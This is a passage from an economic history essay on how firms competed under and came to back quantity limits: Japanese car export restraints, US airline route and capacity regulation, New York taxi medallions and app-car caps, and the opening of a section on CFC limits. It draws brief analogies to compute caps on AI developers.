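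*The cap on cars from Japan, the rescue of Detroit*, by American Compass, a group that favours such policies, credits the limit with creating a car industry in the American South. Chrysler similarly claimed in 1984 that Nissan and Honda had invested nearly $1.2 billion solely because of the limit. It is doubtful that the limit was the only reason, because Honda set up its American manufacturing subsidiary in 1978 and Nissan did so in July 1980, before any limit existed, though the UAW was already pressing Japanese firms to build in America. The limit and the local-content bill more likely sped up plans that the firms had already begun to make.

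In 1993, for the first time, Japanese firms built more cars in the United States than they exported to it. Exports and US production together came to about 3 million cars, up from 1.8 million in 1980. The shift gave American workers jobs, but General Motors, Ford and Chrysler now faced competition from Japanese cars that export limits could not restrict.

Japanese firms also kept moving towards more expensive cars. Honda launched the luxury brand Acura in the United States in 1986, and Toyota and Nissan launched Lexus and Infiniti in 1989. The restraint favoured expensive models and may have encouraged firms to create these brands, but a shortage of quota cannot fully explain them, because Japan's exports were well below the limit by 1989. By 1995 the American government was threatening a 100% tariff on Japanese luxury cars. Levinsohn later analysed the tariff's likely effects.

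Exports fell every year from 1987. MITI cut the limit to 1.65 million cars in 1992 and ended the restraint in March 1994. Kostecki, in *Export-restraint Arrangements and Trade Liberalization*, calls such deals "grey area" measures that conflicted with GATT's principle of treating all trading partners alike. In trade negotiations that concluded in 1994, governments agreed to ban these measures, and the ban took effect in 1995 with the World Trade Organization's new rules. It changed little for Japanese car exports to the United States, which had been below the limit for years.

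## How US airlines competed under route and capacity limits

Japan gave each carmaker its own share of exports, which let the carmakers keep much of the quota rent. American airlines were less fully protected. From 1938 to 1978, a federal agency decided which airlines could fly between which cities and controlled their fares, but each airline chose how many flights to run. The airlines spent much of the potential profit on extra flights, and in 1971 three of them agreed to limit flights as well.

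### Routes closed to newcomers

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 set up the agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board. An airline needed a certificate from the Board for each route between states, but airlines that were already flying were grandfathered in and received certificates for their existing routes. In the 1970s the Department of Transportation told Congress that nineteen trunk carriers, the airlines that flew the main routes, had entered the system this way. The Board had certified no new trunk carriers since, and only eleven were left.

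More than 75 other airlines had applied unsuccessfully for trunk routes since 1950, according to Yesterday's Airlines' *The Regulated Era 1938-1978*, an enthusiast's history. An applicant had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required the new service, and airlines already on the route could object. The Board could also decline to hold a hearing. The economist Alfred Kahn, who later chaired it, recalls in *Is it Time to Re‐regulate the Airline Industry?* that by 1974–75 the Board had refused for almost six years to hear any application for a change of routes.

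After the Second World War, the Board did admit nineteen feeder airlines to serve smaller towns. Eight remained by the 1970s, and they accounted for about 10% of domestic passenger travel.

The trunk carriers earned an average of only 3% on their shareholders' money in the first half of the 1970s, by Kahn's figures, despite closed routes and controlled fares. The Board's target was 12%. John Robson, the Board's chairman from 1975 to 1977, pointed out in a debate with a senator and three airline heads that the industry had earned that much only once in 25 years (Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, *Competition in the Airlines*, 1977).

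### Competing with flights instead of fares

According to Robson, two airlines with a route to themselves had no reason to cut fares. Each still wanted a larger share of the passengers, so it ran more planes or served better food. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in the same debate that airlines were competing on steaks, films and what flight attendants wore. This is non-price competition, in which firms compete on quality, frequency, service or technology when a rule restricts price or quantity. The Japanese carmakers competed in a similar way by improving their cars.

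Extra flights were much more expensive than steaks. Suppose a plane with 120 seats costs $3,600 to fly, however many passengers it carries. The share of seats that the airline must fill to cover this cost is

break-even share = cost of the flight / (fare × number of seats).

| Fare | Passengers needed | Break-even share of seats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $40 | 90 | 75% |
| $50 | 72 | 60% |
| $60 | 60 | 50% |
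| $75 | 48 | 40% |

A higher fare therefore lets an airline fly emptier planes without losing money, and competition gives it a reason to do so. Suppose two airlines share a route with 600 passengers a day and a fixed fare of $60. If each flies four times a day, they fill 62.5% of their seats and each makes a daily profit of $3,600. But passengers favour the airline with more departures. If an airline with five of the nine flights attracts 61% of the passengers, adding a fifth flight raises its profit to $3,960, while its rival loses $360. The rival would then do better by adding a fifth flight too. With five flights each, the planes are half empty and neither airline makes a profit, but an airline that went back to four flights on its own would lose $360 a day.

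Raising the fare would not help for long. At $75, if the airlines lost no passengers, each would earn $4,500 a day from its five flights. But if an airline running six of the eleven flights attracted 59% of the passengers, adding a sixth flight would also be profitable at this fare. Once both airlines had added one, each would fill only 42% of its seats and earn $900 a day.

In *Economic Regulation of Domestic Air Transport* (1974), the economists George Douglas and James Miller argued that once the Board set the fare, competition determined the load factor, the share of seats filled. They found that planes flew emptier on longer routes, where the Board's fares exceeded costs by more, and on routes with more competing airlines.

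Domestic airlines filled 52.2% of their seats in the year to June 1973, according to Whitney (1974), in *Environmental Benefits of Reducing Excess Air Transport Capacity*. On four long routes, most of them coast to coast, the figure had been only 26–36% in early 1971. A recession and much larger planes were partly to blame, but the airlines had made matters worse by how they used the new planes. Robert Timm, a member of the Board, found that on 28 of 34 leading routes where airlines had switched to wide-body jets, they had replaced the old planes one for one and kept the same number of flights, even though the industry widely recognised that this would leave too many empty seats. Robson thought that airlines had wasted much of the benefit of the first jets in the same way a decade earlier, so that neither passengers nor investors gained as much as they should have.

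Extra flights benefited passengers, who waited less and were more likely to find a free seat. Edwin Colodny, head of Allegheny Airlines, said that most complaints he heard were about schedules and service rather than fares, and that business travellers would pay for better service. Douglas and Miller weighed the benefit of extra flights against the cost and concluded that many long routes had too many seats. Because fares were fixed, passengers who would have preferred a cheaper seat on a fuller plane could not buy one. AI developers under a compute cap might similarly spend their savings on competing in ways the cap did not limit.

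### Three airlines agree to fly less

In the example, an agreement to go back from five flights to four would raise each airline's profit from zero to $3,600 a day. American, TWA and United had good reason to want a similar agreement, because together they had lost $131 million in 1970 and another $94 million in the first three months of 1971.

As Whitney explains, the Board had always let airlines decide the number and timing of their flights, and it believed that agreements between airlines on these matters violated the antitrust laws. But it feared that the airlines could not cut flights on their own quickly enough to avoid lasting damage. In March 1971 it let TWA and other airlines begin talks on cutting flights. Board staff had to attend, rival airlines and consumer groups could send observers, and the airlines had to file a full transcript. The airlines identified eighteen possible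 routes, and the Board approved thirteen of them for negotiation. Three airlines reached an agreement covering four routes, which the Board approved in August for a year, with two members dissenting.

| Route | Weekly round trips before | Limit to May 1972 | Limit for summer 1972 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York–Los Angeles | 185 | 132 | 157 |
| New York–San Francisco | 143 | 89 | 121 |
| Chicago–San Francisco | 147 | 105 | 126 |
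| Washington–Los Angeles | 73 | 66 | 69 |

Airlines usually set these limits by forecasting the number of passengers and choosing a target load factor, which together determined the total number of seats. The three airlines aimed for 50% off-peak and 60% in summer. Airlines generally divided the seats according to their past schedules, so an airline that had run too many flights could claim a larger share. American, Eastern and Pan American tried at the same time to reach an agreement for flights between New York and San Juan, but failed in the 90 days the Board allowed. They reached one in 1972, and in 1973 the Board approved shares of 35% for American, 37% for Eastern and 28% for Pan American.

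TWA lost $18 million on the four routes in the six months to March 1971. In the same months a year later, with the agreement in force, it earned $4.8 million on them. TWA and American each saved about $12 million in the first six months, and United's operating profit rose by $4 million. Timm compiled the TWA comparison to argue for renewing the agreement, and passenger traffic was starting to recover anyway. But TWA's load factor rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 3.3 points for airlines on comparable routes without an agreement, a difference that recovery alone is unlikely to explain.

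The cuts eliminated 12,600 flights in the first year and saved 120 million gallons of fuel, more than 1.5% of what the trunk airlines had used in 1971. Timm also emphasised that the cuts reduced noise and congestion at airports. But passengers had fewer flights to choose from, and the agreement did not require the airlines to lower their fares.

### What the other airlines objected to

Other airlines worried that the three airlines in the agreement would use their spare planes to compete for passengers elsewhere. The agreement limited flights on only four routes, so the three could add flights on any other route they were allowed to serve. The Board said it was relying on the three airlines' promise not to move capacity on a large scale. When rivals complained that they were doing so anyway, the Board found the shift too small to matter and refused to make them report where the planes had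 gone. The airline that had asked for those reports did not pursue the matter, and Whitney presumes this was because it was close to completing a capacity agreement of its own.

The pilots' union wanted a hearing on the agreement's effect on jobs and competition, and took the Board to court when it refused to hold one. In 1973 the union conceded that none of its members had suffered significant harm that it could fairly blame on the agreement.

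At first the Board treated the agreements as a temporary exception. In November 1972 it extended them only to the following April, to give the airlines time to return to setting their own schedules. Timm, who was new to the Board, disagreed that the problem was temporary. He argued that an airline that cut flights alone would lose most of the passengers on those flights to its competitors, as happens in the example, so only a joint cut could work. He became chairman within months. In April 1973 the Board described excess capacity as "chronic and persistent" and invited airlines to propose more agreements, with targets of perhaps 65%. It offered to suggest routes itself if the airlines proposed none.

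### The fuel crisis and the end of the agreements

Both agreements lapsed in April 1973, but American, TWA and United soon made a new one covering four routes. Then, in October, the government rationed jet fuel, and the three airlines agreed to cut flights on another twenty routes. The Board approved these cuts within about a week, reasoning that airlines acting alone would keep too many flights on competitive routes and abandon routes with few passengers.

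The Justice Department replied that this made no business sense, since an airline usually makes more money on a route it has to itself. The Department of Transportation also opposed the agreements. Braniff, a smaller trunk airline, feared that its competitors would use the fuel they saved to fly more on routes where Braniff was short of fuel.

The fuel shortage eased in 1974, but in July the Board approved almost the same cuts again by three votes to two. In November an administrative law judge ruled that the agreements made for economic reasons were against the public interest. The following April, in *United States of America v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1975), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit set aside the July approval. The court accepted that an emergency had justified the first decision, but said the Board had since had ample time to gather evidence and had not asked the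 airlines what they would cut without an agreement. The last extension ran only to June 1975. By then the Ford administration was working on wider reform, and papers at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library describe a bill that would have banned such agreements.

### Cheap flights in California and Texas

The Board had no authority over flights within a single state. Airlines that flew only within California, Texas or Florida could therefore charge much less than the Board's fares, and anyone could see the difference. Kennedy gave several examples in 1977.

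| Route | Fare under the Board | Fare within one state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dallas–San Antonio | $41 | $15–25 |
| Miami–Orlando | $36 | $18 |
| Boston–Washington, 399 miles | $56 | – |
| San Diego–San Francisco, 456 miles | – | $32 |

The comparison on the first two routes is the most convincing, because distance, weather and airports were much the same for both kinds of airline. Part of the gap is explained by the number of passengers on each flight. Pacific Southwest Airlines, which flew only in California, fitted 158 seats in a Boeing 727 and filled 60% of them, or about 95 passengers a flight. American fitted 121 seats in the same plane and filled 55%, or about 67 passengers. If a flight cost both airlines the same, Pacific Southwest's cost per passenger was about 30% lower.

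The regulated airlines replied that these were special cases. Albert Casey, American's president, said that airlines flying short distances within a state did not have to provide meals or transcontinental service, though he put the cost of food at only about 2% of the ticket price. Colodny blamed cheap labour in Texas. Lamar Muse, president of Southwest Airlines, answered that his new pilots earned $800 a month and Colodny's earned $750. Southwest also paid more for fuel than American, but it saved money by using fewer gates. At San Antonio it handled 26,000 passengers a month through one gate, while Braniff used four gates for 27,000.

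A more serious objection was that low fares would work only on busy routes. Colodny counted just 32 US routes with more than 1,000 passengers a day. Muse answered that low fares could make a route busy. After Southwest started flying to the Rio Grande Valley, traffic there rose from 123,000 passengers in 1974 to 500,000 in 1976. His figures came from one fast-growing state, so they did not prove that every small town would do as well.

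Economists had been proposing major changes since at least 1951 (Levine 1976, *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry*), but Congress had shown little interest. In 1975 Kennedy held hearings on the Board, at which 72 witnesses testified over ten days. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation* traces the hearings to the Board's attempt to end cheap charter fares across the Atlantic. According to an insider's account on FindLaw, the acting Secretary of Transportation testified for deregulation that February, the first executive branch official to do so.

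The Board itself then came to favor deregulation. A committee it had set up in response to the hearings recommended it, and under Robson the Board asked Congress to change the law. Kahn took over as chairman in 1977. In a 1978 lecture, he said that he and his colleagues had been applying the principle that a price should equal the cost to society of supplying one more unit. Carrying one more passenger on a half-empty plane costs very little, which is a strong argument for allowing discounts. In 1977 GAO, Congress's audit office, updated an earlier study and found that less regulation could have lowered both costs and fares between 1969 and 1974.

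### United changes sides

Most of the trunk airlines opposed reform, but United, the largest domestic airline, supported it. The Board had tended to give new routes to smaller airlines to help them catch up, which left United little room to grow. Its chief executive, Richard Ferris, wanted United to be free to choose its own routes and fares. United had supported a limit on flights in 1971, when it was losing money, but it opposed the route limits, which held it back more than its rivals.

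Size and money alone do not explain the split, because American was also strong but opposed the bill. When asked whether American would survive deregulation, Casey said it would "whip Allegheny". His main concern was finance. Five large insurance companies had once funded at least 85% of the country's aircraft, and he said they would not lend while the rules were uncertain. American expected to need $2.5 billion for planes over the next eight years, and another $1.4 billion to meet noise rules.

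*Who stands where?* (1977), an article in the staff newsletter of Piedmont, a regional airline, collects other airlines' testimony to the Senate. TWA's president said that the industry was already highly competitive and asked for more time, during which airlines could change fares by up to 15% a year. Western's chairman called regulation essential to dependable service. Eastern's president, Frank Borman, predicted that only a few powerful airlines would survive. National's chairman did not see how fares could fall when fuel, labour and equipment cost so much.

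The smaller airlines feared the big ones, so their trade association wanted deregulation to start with the busiest routes, to keep the trunk airlines out of small and medium-sized markets. In a debate with Kennedy and others, Colodny went further and proposed barring American, United, Northwest and Delta from any new route for at least five years. Kennedy's bill already included some temporary advantages for smaller airlines. The unions opposed deregulation, partly because they feared new airlines would undercut wages.

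Several airlines argued that profitable routes paid for unprofitable ones, and that open competition would end flights on the routes that lost money. Kennedy's investigators examined some of the airlines' books and found no significant sign of such subsidies. Caltech's *Airline Regulation* (1976) points out that American ran many flights a day between Boston, New York and Washington, and had not asked to stop, even though it claimed to be losing money on them. Still, an airline might have good reason to keep a losing route. Casey said American sold seats from San Diego to Los Angeles below cost because those passengers went on to fill its flights to Chicago and New York.

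Casey also warned that open competition would waste at least a billion gallons of fuel in its first year, because more airlines would fly half-empty planes on the same routes. This was a fair description of what happened under fixed fares, so Casey was using the main fault of the existing system as an argument against changing it. Muse replied that a sensible airline would enter a crowded route only by charging less than the others and attracting new passengers, as Southwest had done.

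The trunk airlines supported route and capacity limits even though their profits were low. A firm that earns little under a restriction may still back it if it expects to earn even less without it. These airlines had built their fleets, union contracts and airport leases around routes that newcomers could not enter, and Southwest's low costs showed that a newcomer might undercut their fares.

### Fares and profits after 1978

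Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. The Board lost control of routes at the end of 1981 and of domestic fares a year later, and it closed at the end of 1984. New airlines entered many large markets, and fares changed when they arrived, which suggests that the threat of competition alone had not been enough to keep fares at competitive levels.

Kahn later wrote in an encyclopedia article that average fares per mile fell by 30% after inflation between 1976 and 1990. He was defending his own reform, but he acknowledged that fares had been falling before deregulation too, so not all of the drop was due to the new law. He cited estimates that fares were 10–18% lower than they would have been under the Board's old formulas, which saved travellers $5–10 billion a year. By the 2010s, American airlines were filling more than 80% of their domestic seats, compared with about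 half in the early 1970s.

The airlines did less well. The economist Severin Borenstein calculated in *Why Can't US Airlines Make Money?* (2011) that they had lost nearly $60 billion in 2009 dollars on domestic flights since deregulation, mostly after 2000. He attributed much of this to weak demand after the attacks of September 2001 and to the older airlines' higher costs compared with low-cost competitors. Deregulation contributed a good deal to the second cause by letting those competitors in. The losses of the early 1980s, when a recession coincided with expensive fuel, are harder to blame on deregulation. Kahn points out that the large airlines had lost similar amounts under the same conditions in 1974–75, when they were tightly regulated, and that 1978 and 1979 were profitable years.

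Braniff's managers refused to believe that deregulation would last. According to Yesterday's Airlines, the airline rushed to claim new routes so that it would hold them when regulation returned. In effect, it was trying to build a large baseline for limits that never came, and the expense of expanding was a major cause of its failure.

Colodny adapted better to deregulation. His airline, Allegheny, became USAir, and he opposed later calls to bring back the old controls. FEE, a free-market group, quotes him as saying that re-regulation would be "a step backward". Peltzman's point about firms learning to live with a new rule seems to apply to the removal of a rule too. By then Colodny's airline had reorganised itself around open competition, and it would have had to start again if the old system had returned.

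## How taxi medallions turned a limit into property

In 1937 New York City stopped issuing taxi licences but let existing owners keep theirs, much as existing airlines kept their routes in 1938. Cab owners could also sell their licences. By 2014 licences that had cost $10 to renew in the 1930s were selling for about $1 million each, and many buyers had borrowed heavily to pay for them. Those buyers had far more to lose than the first owners if the limit ended.

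### The freeze of 1937

So many people took up cab driving in the Depression that New York had 21,000 cabs in 1931. The glut lowered drivers' earnings and congested the streets, as Schaller and Gilbert explain in *Villain or Bogeyman?* (1996). During a strike in 1934, independent drivers and fleet employees fought each other, according to The Village Voice's *Why Are There So Damn Many Ubers?* In 1937 the city passed the Haas Act, which barred new licences. Each licensed cab carries a metal medallion on its hood, and the word now also means the licence.

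The Act renewed existing licences automatically and let owners sell them to any buyer the city approved. It also kept licences for individual owners separate from those for fleets, so that fleets could not buy out the owner-drivers. The city could issue more licences if it found that the public needed them, but it never used this power before removing the clause in 1971.

City Journal's *New York's Unsung Taxi Triumph* describes the limit as a move by taxi owners to hold back competition from the unemployed. The legal scholar Katrina Wyman, whom Song (2018) quotes in *New York City Medallion Market's Rise, Fall, and Regulation Implications*, found no evidence that the Act's drafters meant to create a valuable property right. Both accounts could be right, since owners may have wanted fewer rivals without expecting the licence to become valuable. City Limits cites a historian of the trade who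 writes that nobody expected a medallion to be worth more than its $10 fee.

New York's limit on taxi licences had no effect on the market until demand recovered after the Second World War. The city had about 13,500 licensed cabs in 1937, but the number fell to 11,787 over the next decade because some owners left the trade or would not pay to renew. They are unlikely to have given up licences they could have sold.

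### From yearly rent to a price

A medallion's price depends on the quota rent that buyers expect it to earn. Suppose a medallion brings its owner $20,000 a year more than the same work and capital would earn elsewhere, and buyers want a 5% return. They will pay up to $400,000, because 5% of $400,000 is $20,000. If they also expect the rent to grow, or fear that the limit will end, the price is roughly

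price = *R* / (*r* + *h* − *g*),

where *R* is next year's rent, *r* is the return buyers want, *h* is the chance each year that the limit ends and *g* is the yearly growth in the rent. If buyers expect the rent to grow by 2% a year for ever, the price rises to about $667,000. If instead they see a 5% chance each year that the limit will end, it drops to $200,000, even though the medallion still earns $20,000. The price can therefore collapse before the income does. Tradable compute allowances could acquire a price in the same way.

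Song, then a high-school student, compiled average prices from the records of the Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC), the city agency that has regulated cabs since 1971. These prices are not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Medallions | Individual medallion | Fleet medallion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1947 | 11,787 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 1960 | 11,787 | $20,825 | $19,450 |
| 1970 | 11,787 | $28,000 | $14,000 |
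| 1980 | 11,787 | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| 1990 | 11,787 | $128,400 | $135,700 |
| 2000 | 12,187 | $217,125 | $253,864 |
| 2010 | 13,237 | $595,118 | $736,200 |
| 2013 | 13,437 | $904,008 | $1,162,381 |
| 2014 | 13,587 | $977,729 | $1,127,371 |
| 2015 | 13,587 | $736,667 | $852,500 |
| 2017 | 13,587 | $285,168 | $249,891 |

The average prices near the peak are shaky because only 84 medallions changed hands in 2014. In November that year, the New York Times found that prices for individual medallions had fallen 17% from their 2013 peak, while the TLC's published figures showed them as flat, according to a reprint in VI Consortium's *As Uber Continues To See Rapid Growth, Taxi Medallion Price Plummets* (2014). The TLC then removed its figures.

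A medallion's price includes only the part of the rent that goes to its owner. Many owners lease their cabs to drivers for a flat fee, so owners and drivers divide the extra revenue from a fare increase. Schaller and Gilbert found that after fares rose in 1987, a fleet driver took in about $29 more per shift and paid $12.50 more to lease the cab. A union contract at some fleets limited the owners to half of any such gain, and other owners followed it to keep their drivers.

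Owners had taken a larger share earlier in the decade, when fleets stopped paying drivers a commission and began charging them lease fees. Between 1981 and 1986 a fleet's income per shift, on a comparable basis, rose from $33 to $57, while drivers' pay and benefits fell by 11%. The average price of a fleet medallion rose from $50,000 to $92,900 over the same years, although the number of medallions did not change.

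### Tullock's trap

In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, Tullock (1975) tried to explain why many government programmes that seem designed to help an industry leave the people in it no better off than anyone else. He argued that the gains go to whoever is in the industry when the programme begins. Later entrants pay a price that already includes all the expected future benefits, so they earn only a normal return, but they would still lose heavily if the programme ended. His main example was taxi medallions.

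In the $400,000 example, an owner who got the medallion free in 1937 could sell it and retire with the whole gain. Suppose the buyer puts in $80,000 and borrows the rest at 5%. Interest takes $16,000 of the $20,000 rent, leaving $4,000, an ordinary 5% return on the buyer's own money. If the city then abolished the limit, the buyer would lose the $80,000 and still owe $320,000. The buyer gains nothing unusual from the limit but has a stronger reason than the first owner to defend it.

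Tullock's claim of normal returns depends on buyers predicting the rent correctly. The Manhattan Institute calculates that a medallion's price rose by more than 2,700% from 1975 to 2013, while the Dow Jones share index rose by 1,675%. That is about 9.2% a year against 7.9%, excluding lease income from medallions and dividends from shares. Medallion buyers in those years earned more than a normal return, but by much less than the totals suggest, and people who bought near the end did far worse.

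The trap also makes reform harder to design. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, argued that New York could no longer deregulate its cabs because doing so would wipe out owners' savings. Phasing out the limit would not help much, since few people would buy an asset that was certain to lose value. Dublin gave its established operators new licences that they could sell to newcomers. If doubling the number of licences cut the yearly rent on each from $20,000 to $8,000, an owner with one licence would lose $240,000 of its value. An owner who received a second licence would lose only $80,000 in total. Kay thought this reduced the problem but did not remove it.

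New York mayors Ed Koch and David Dinkins tried to raise the limit in the 1980s and early 1990s and failed. In *Problematic Private Property*, Wyman (2013) attributes the survival of medallions to pressure from powerful interest groups and considers them an inefficient form of property. City Journal defends them as a rough substitute for a congestion charge, at least in the crowded parts of Manhattan. But a congestion charge would have raised money for the city, whereas most of the value of medallions went to private owners.

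The city added 1,800 medallions between 1996 and 2014, an increase of 15%, but prices kept rising because demand grew faster. It sold many of them at auction, so it collected the expected future rent itself. In February 2014, the city received 297 bids for 168 individual medallions, as Wyman (2017) recounts in *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber*. The winning bids ranged from about $805,000 to $965,000 each and totaled at least $135 million. The auctions also gave the city a financial reason to keep medallions scarce.

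### Loans at the peak

Easy loans helped buyers pay these prices. After the 1987 fare increase, the price of an individual medallion rose from $100,000 to $125,000, but the buyer's monthly payment stayed at $1,490 because lenders extended the typical loan from seven years to ten. Low interest rates after the 2008 financial crisis had a similar effect. If buyers accept a 4% return instead of 5%, the price in the formula rises by a quarter for the same rent.

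Owners who had bought cheaply could also borrow against their medallions. An early owner who borrowed against the higher price and spent the money would be almost as exposed to a fall in medallion prices as a recent buyer.

Song cites estimates that leasing out a medallion brought in $30,000 to $80,000 a year in 2012. At the low end, a buyer who paid $1 million would earn only 3% a year and would need the price to keep rising. At the 2014 auction, a cab driver with ten years' experience and his partner paid $910,013 for a medallion, which the driver expected to finance his retirement. By December, 58 people who had bid a total of $47 million at the city's recent auctions had backed out.

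### How the apps avoided the limit

A medallion gave its owner the exclusive right to pick up passengers who hailed a cab on the street. For-hire vehicles, which passengers booked in advance, needed a different licence, and the city did not limit their number. Some had always competed with cabs. In 1990–91, New Yorkers took for-hire vehicles on 42% of trips from Manhattan to Kennedy airport and medallion cabs on only 16%. Medallion prices still rose over the following two decades, presumably because someone who wanted a ride at once usually had to hail a cab.

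Uber entered New York in 2011 under the for-hire rules. A passenger with a smartphone could book a car almost as quickly as hailing one, so the legal distinction between the two no longer gave medallion owners much protection from competition. The number of for-hire vehicles rose from under 40,000 in 2010 to over 120,000 in 2019, according to the City of New York. Kay had been right that the city would find it hard to abolish the medallion limit, but the city made the limit matter much less by leaving the for-hire category open.

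The city suggested in a court brief that its green cabs, which could take street hails outside central Manhattan from 2013, might have helped lower medallion prices. Wyman thinks Uber had a much larger effect, because green cabs worked in areas that medallion cabs had rarely served.

Medallion owners and lenders in several cities sued, often claiming that the government had taken their property without compensation. By early 2017, courts had rejected these claims in every case they had decided, including one in New York. In a Milwaukee case, Judge Richard Posner, who had found weaknesses in the capture theory in 1974, wrote that a permit gives its owner a right to operate a taxi. The Daily Signal's *Taxi Monopolies Hurt Opportunity* reports that he found the claim close to absurd. A medallion was thus property that its owner could sell or mortgage, but the owner had no right to the scarcity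 that made it valuable.

### The fall and the debt relief

Lenders foreclosed on 77 medallions between late 2014 and the end of 2017. Loans on the 62 individual medallions among them averaged about $588,000, roughly twice the average price in 2017. According to City Limits, people who bought at high prices still owed $500,000 to $600,000 on average, for medallions that were by then worth $120,000 to $150,000.

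Taxi drivers went on a hunger strike for debt relief in 2021, and Zohran Mamdani, now the city's mayor, joined them (*Robotaxis could be coming to New York City*, The Independent). The city and the largest lender then agreed that the lender would reduce the loans and the city would guarantee what remained. Borrowers began to receive the relief in 2022. Wyman had argued in 2017 that there was no general economic case for compensating medallion owners, though fairness might justify helping some of them. She wanted any help to be money, not new protection from competition. The debt relief fit that approach, but the city also limited the number of app cars.

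The price has since recovered slightly. *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%*, an October 2025 report in the trade newsletter AutoMarketplace, puts it at $115,000, up from $90,000 a year earlier. At a 5% return with no expected growth, that price implies a quota rent of $5,750 a year, compared with $50,000 for a medallion that sold for $1 million.

### Keeping robotaxis out

New York's cab drivers may face competition from driverless cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began testing eight cars in Manhattan and downtown Brooklyn in 2025, each with a human behind the wheel. Its permits expired on 31 March 2026, and neither the city nor the state renewed them, according to Clubic's *New York va-t-elle autoriser les robotaxis Waymo dans ses rues ?* In January, Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed allowing commercial robotaxis elsewhere in the state, but she withdrew the plan a month later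 for lack of support. Two unions had campaigned against it, including the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents about 28,000 drivers.

Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, gives the taxi lobby much of the credit. The low price of medallions suggests that owners' wish to protect an asset is now only part of the explanation. Robotaxis would also threaten the jobs of app drivers. But the medallion collapse still affects the politics, because taxi drivers' losses have become an argument for limiting robotaxis. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Stopped Testing Robotaxis In New York City, So What Now?* reports that when a journalist asked Mamdani about Waymo, he spoke of taxi drivers who had been promised a path to the middle class and then lost it.

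Safety is also in dispute. In July 2026 a research team at Hunter College claimed that Waymo's cars were less safe than New York's for-hire vehicles, then retracted the study after Waymo pointed out serious errors. The revised version found that Waymo's cars had 62% fewer crashes with injuries, as Nessen (2026) reports in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*. A bill in Congress would reduce the power of states and cities to regulate driverless cars, so Waymo may not need to win over New York's officials.

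### The 2018 cap on app cars

Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting app cars in 2015 but dropped the plan after the app companies fought it. On 8 August 2018 the city council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing new for-hire vehicle licences for a year, except for wheelchair-accessible cars. The app companies then had about 80,000 cars and provided 17 million rides a month (Fleishman, 2018, *New York Freezes Ride-Sharing Vehicles, Orders Minimum Wage for Uber, Lyft Drivers*). A city study later found that for-hire vehicles made up 30% of traffic in the core of Manhattan and spent 41% of their time there without passengers. The complaints about low pay and crowded streets were much like those of 1937.

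By 2018 Uber and Lyft were incumbents, but they still opposed the limit. Uber said the limit would threaten one of the city's few reliable forms of transport and asked for a congestion charge instead, according to Auto Rental News. Lyft predicted that the new rules could take at least 25% of drivers off the road. Unionized drivers celebrated the limit with the mayor, WRAL reports.

This division makes sense given who would hold the quota. The city licenses each vehicle, and drivers or fleet owners generally supply them, so the companies did not receive the scarce licences. The companies were also still growing quickly, and the limit could slow that growth. A congestion charge would have raised the cost of each trip but left the companies free to add cars.

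The city extended the freeze in 2019 and has kept most of it since. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026) counts 103,618 licensed for-hire vehicles, 14% fewer than in August 2019. Yet Uber and Lyft together provided 22.1 million trips in December 2025, 4.9% more than a year earlier and about 30% more than the monthly figure in 2018. Passengers waited 5.4 minutes on average in January 2026, up from 4.8 a year before but within the range since 2018. So Lyft's warning was wrong about service, though the pandemic makes it hard to tell how much of the fall in vehicles the limit caused.

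Service has grown partly because Uber has found a way around the limit. It forwards trip requests to medallion cabs through two other apps, including more than 800,000 from Manhattan alone in one recent month. This lets its own drivers spend more time in the outer boroughs. Uber originally grew by avoiding the medallion system, but it now uses medallion cabs as extra capacity, which may also help explain the rise in medallion prices.

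There are some signs that the 2018 freeze protected Uber and Lyft. It made building a fleet harder for a new company. The freeze covered Uber, Lyft and Via (Axios, *NYC votes to cap ride-hailing cars and set minimum driver wage*, 2018), but only Uber and Lyft now hold the licence for high-volume services. However, a newcomer could still recruit the drivers of existing cars, and Via may have left for other reasons.

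The city's minimum pay rules, in force since 2019, complicate the comparison. They encourage companies to keep drivers busy, so companies have less reason to want many idle cars. Uber and Lyft at times locked drivers out of their apps to avoid the cost of the pay rules, and some drivers reported losing nearly half their income. The lockouts suggest that the companies had no general shortage of cars at those times. The limit on vehicles probably cost Uber and Lyft much less than they had feared, and it may have helped them by keeping idle time down.

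That does not show that the limit raised their profits. Trips and waiting times do not measure what the companies earned, and their fares also reflect the pay rules and the congestion charge that began in 2025. There is no good evidence that they came to defend the freeze either. In its 2026 review, the TLC reported that some drivers and some bases, the businesses that dispatch for-hire cars, still wanted new licences. It did not name the bases, so it is unclear whether Uber and Lyft were among them. The TLC refused the request, and 97% of the 1,241 new licences it issued in the year to January 2026 were for wheelchair-accessible cars.

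## Why chemical makers came to back limits on CFCs

Governments limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because they were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, an American company and the largest maker of CFCs, opposed limits for over a decade. It then supported an international limit in 1986, and in 1988 announced that it would stop making CFCs. DuPont also hoped to profit from whatever replaced them, and people still disagree about whether that or the danger to the ozone layer mattered more in its change of position.

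### How CFCs damage the ozone layer

CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn or corrode metal, they are not toxic, and they were cheap to make. Companies began selling them in 1928 to replace dangerous refrigerants, and later used them in spray cans, air conditioners and foams, and as solvents for cleaning electronics.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs are stable enough to drift unchanged into the stratosphere. There they break down and release chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancers and cataracts and harms crops.

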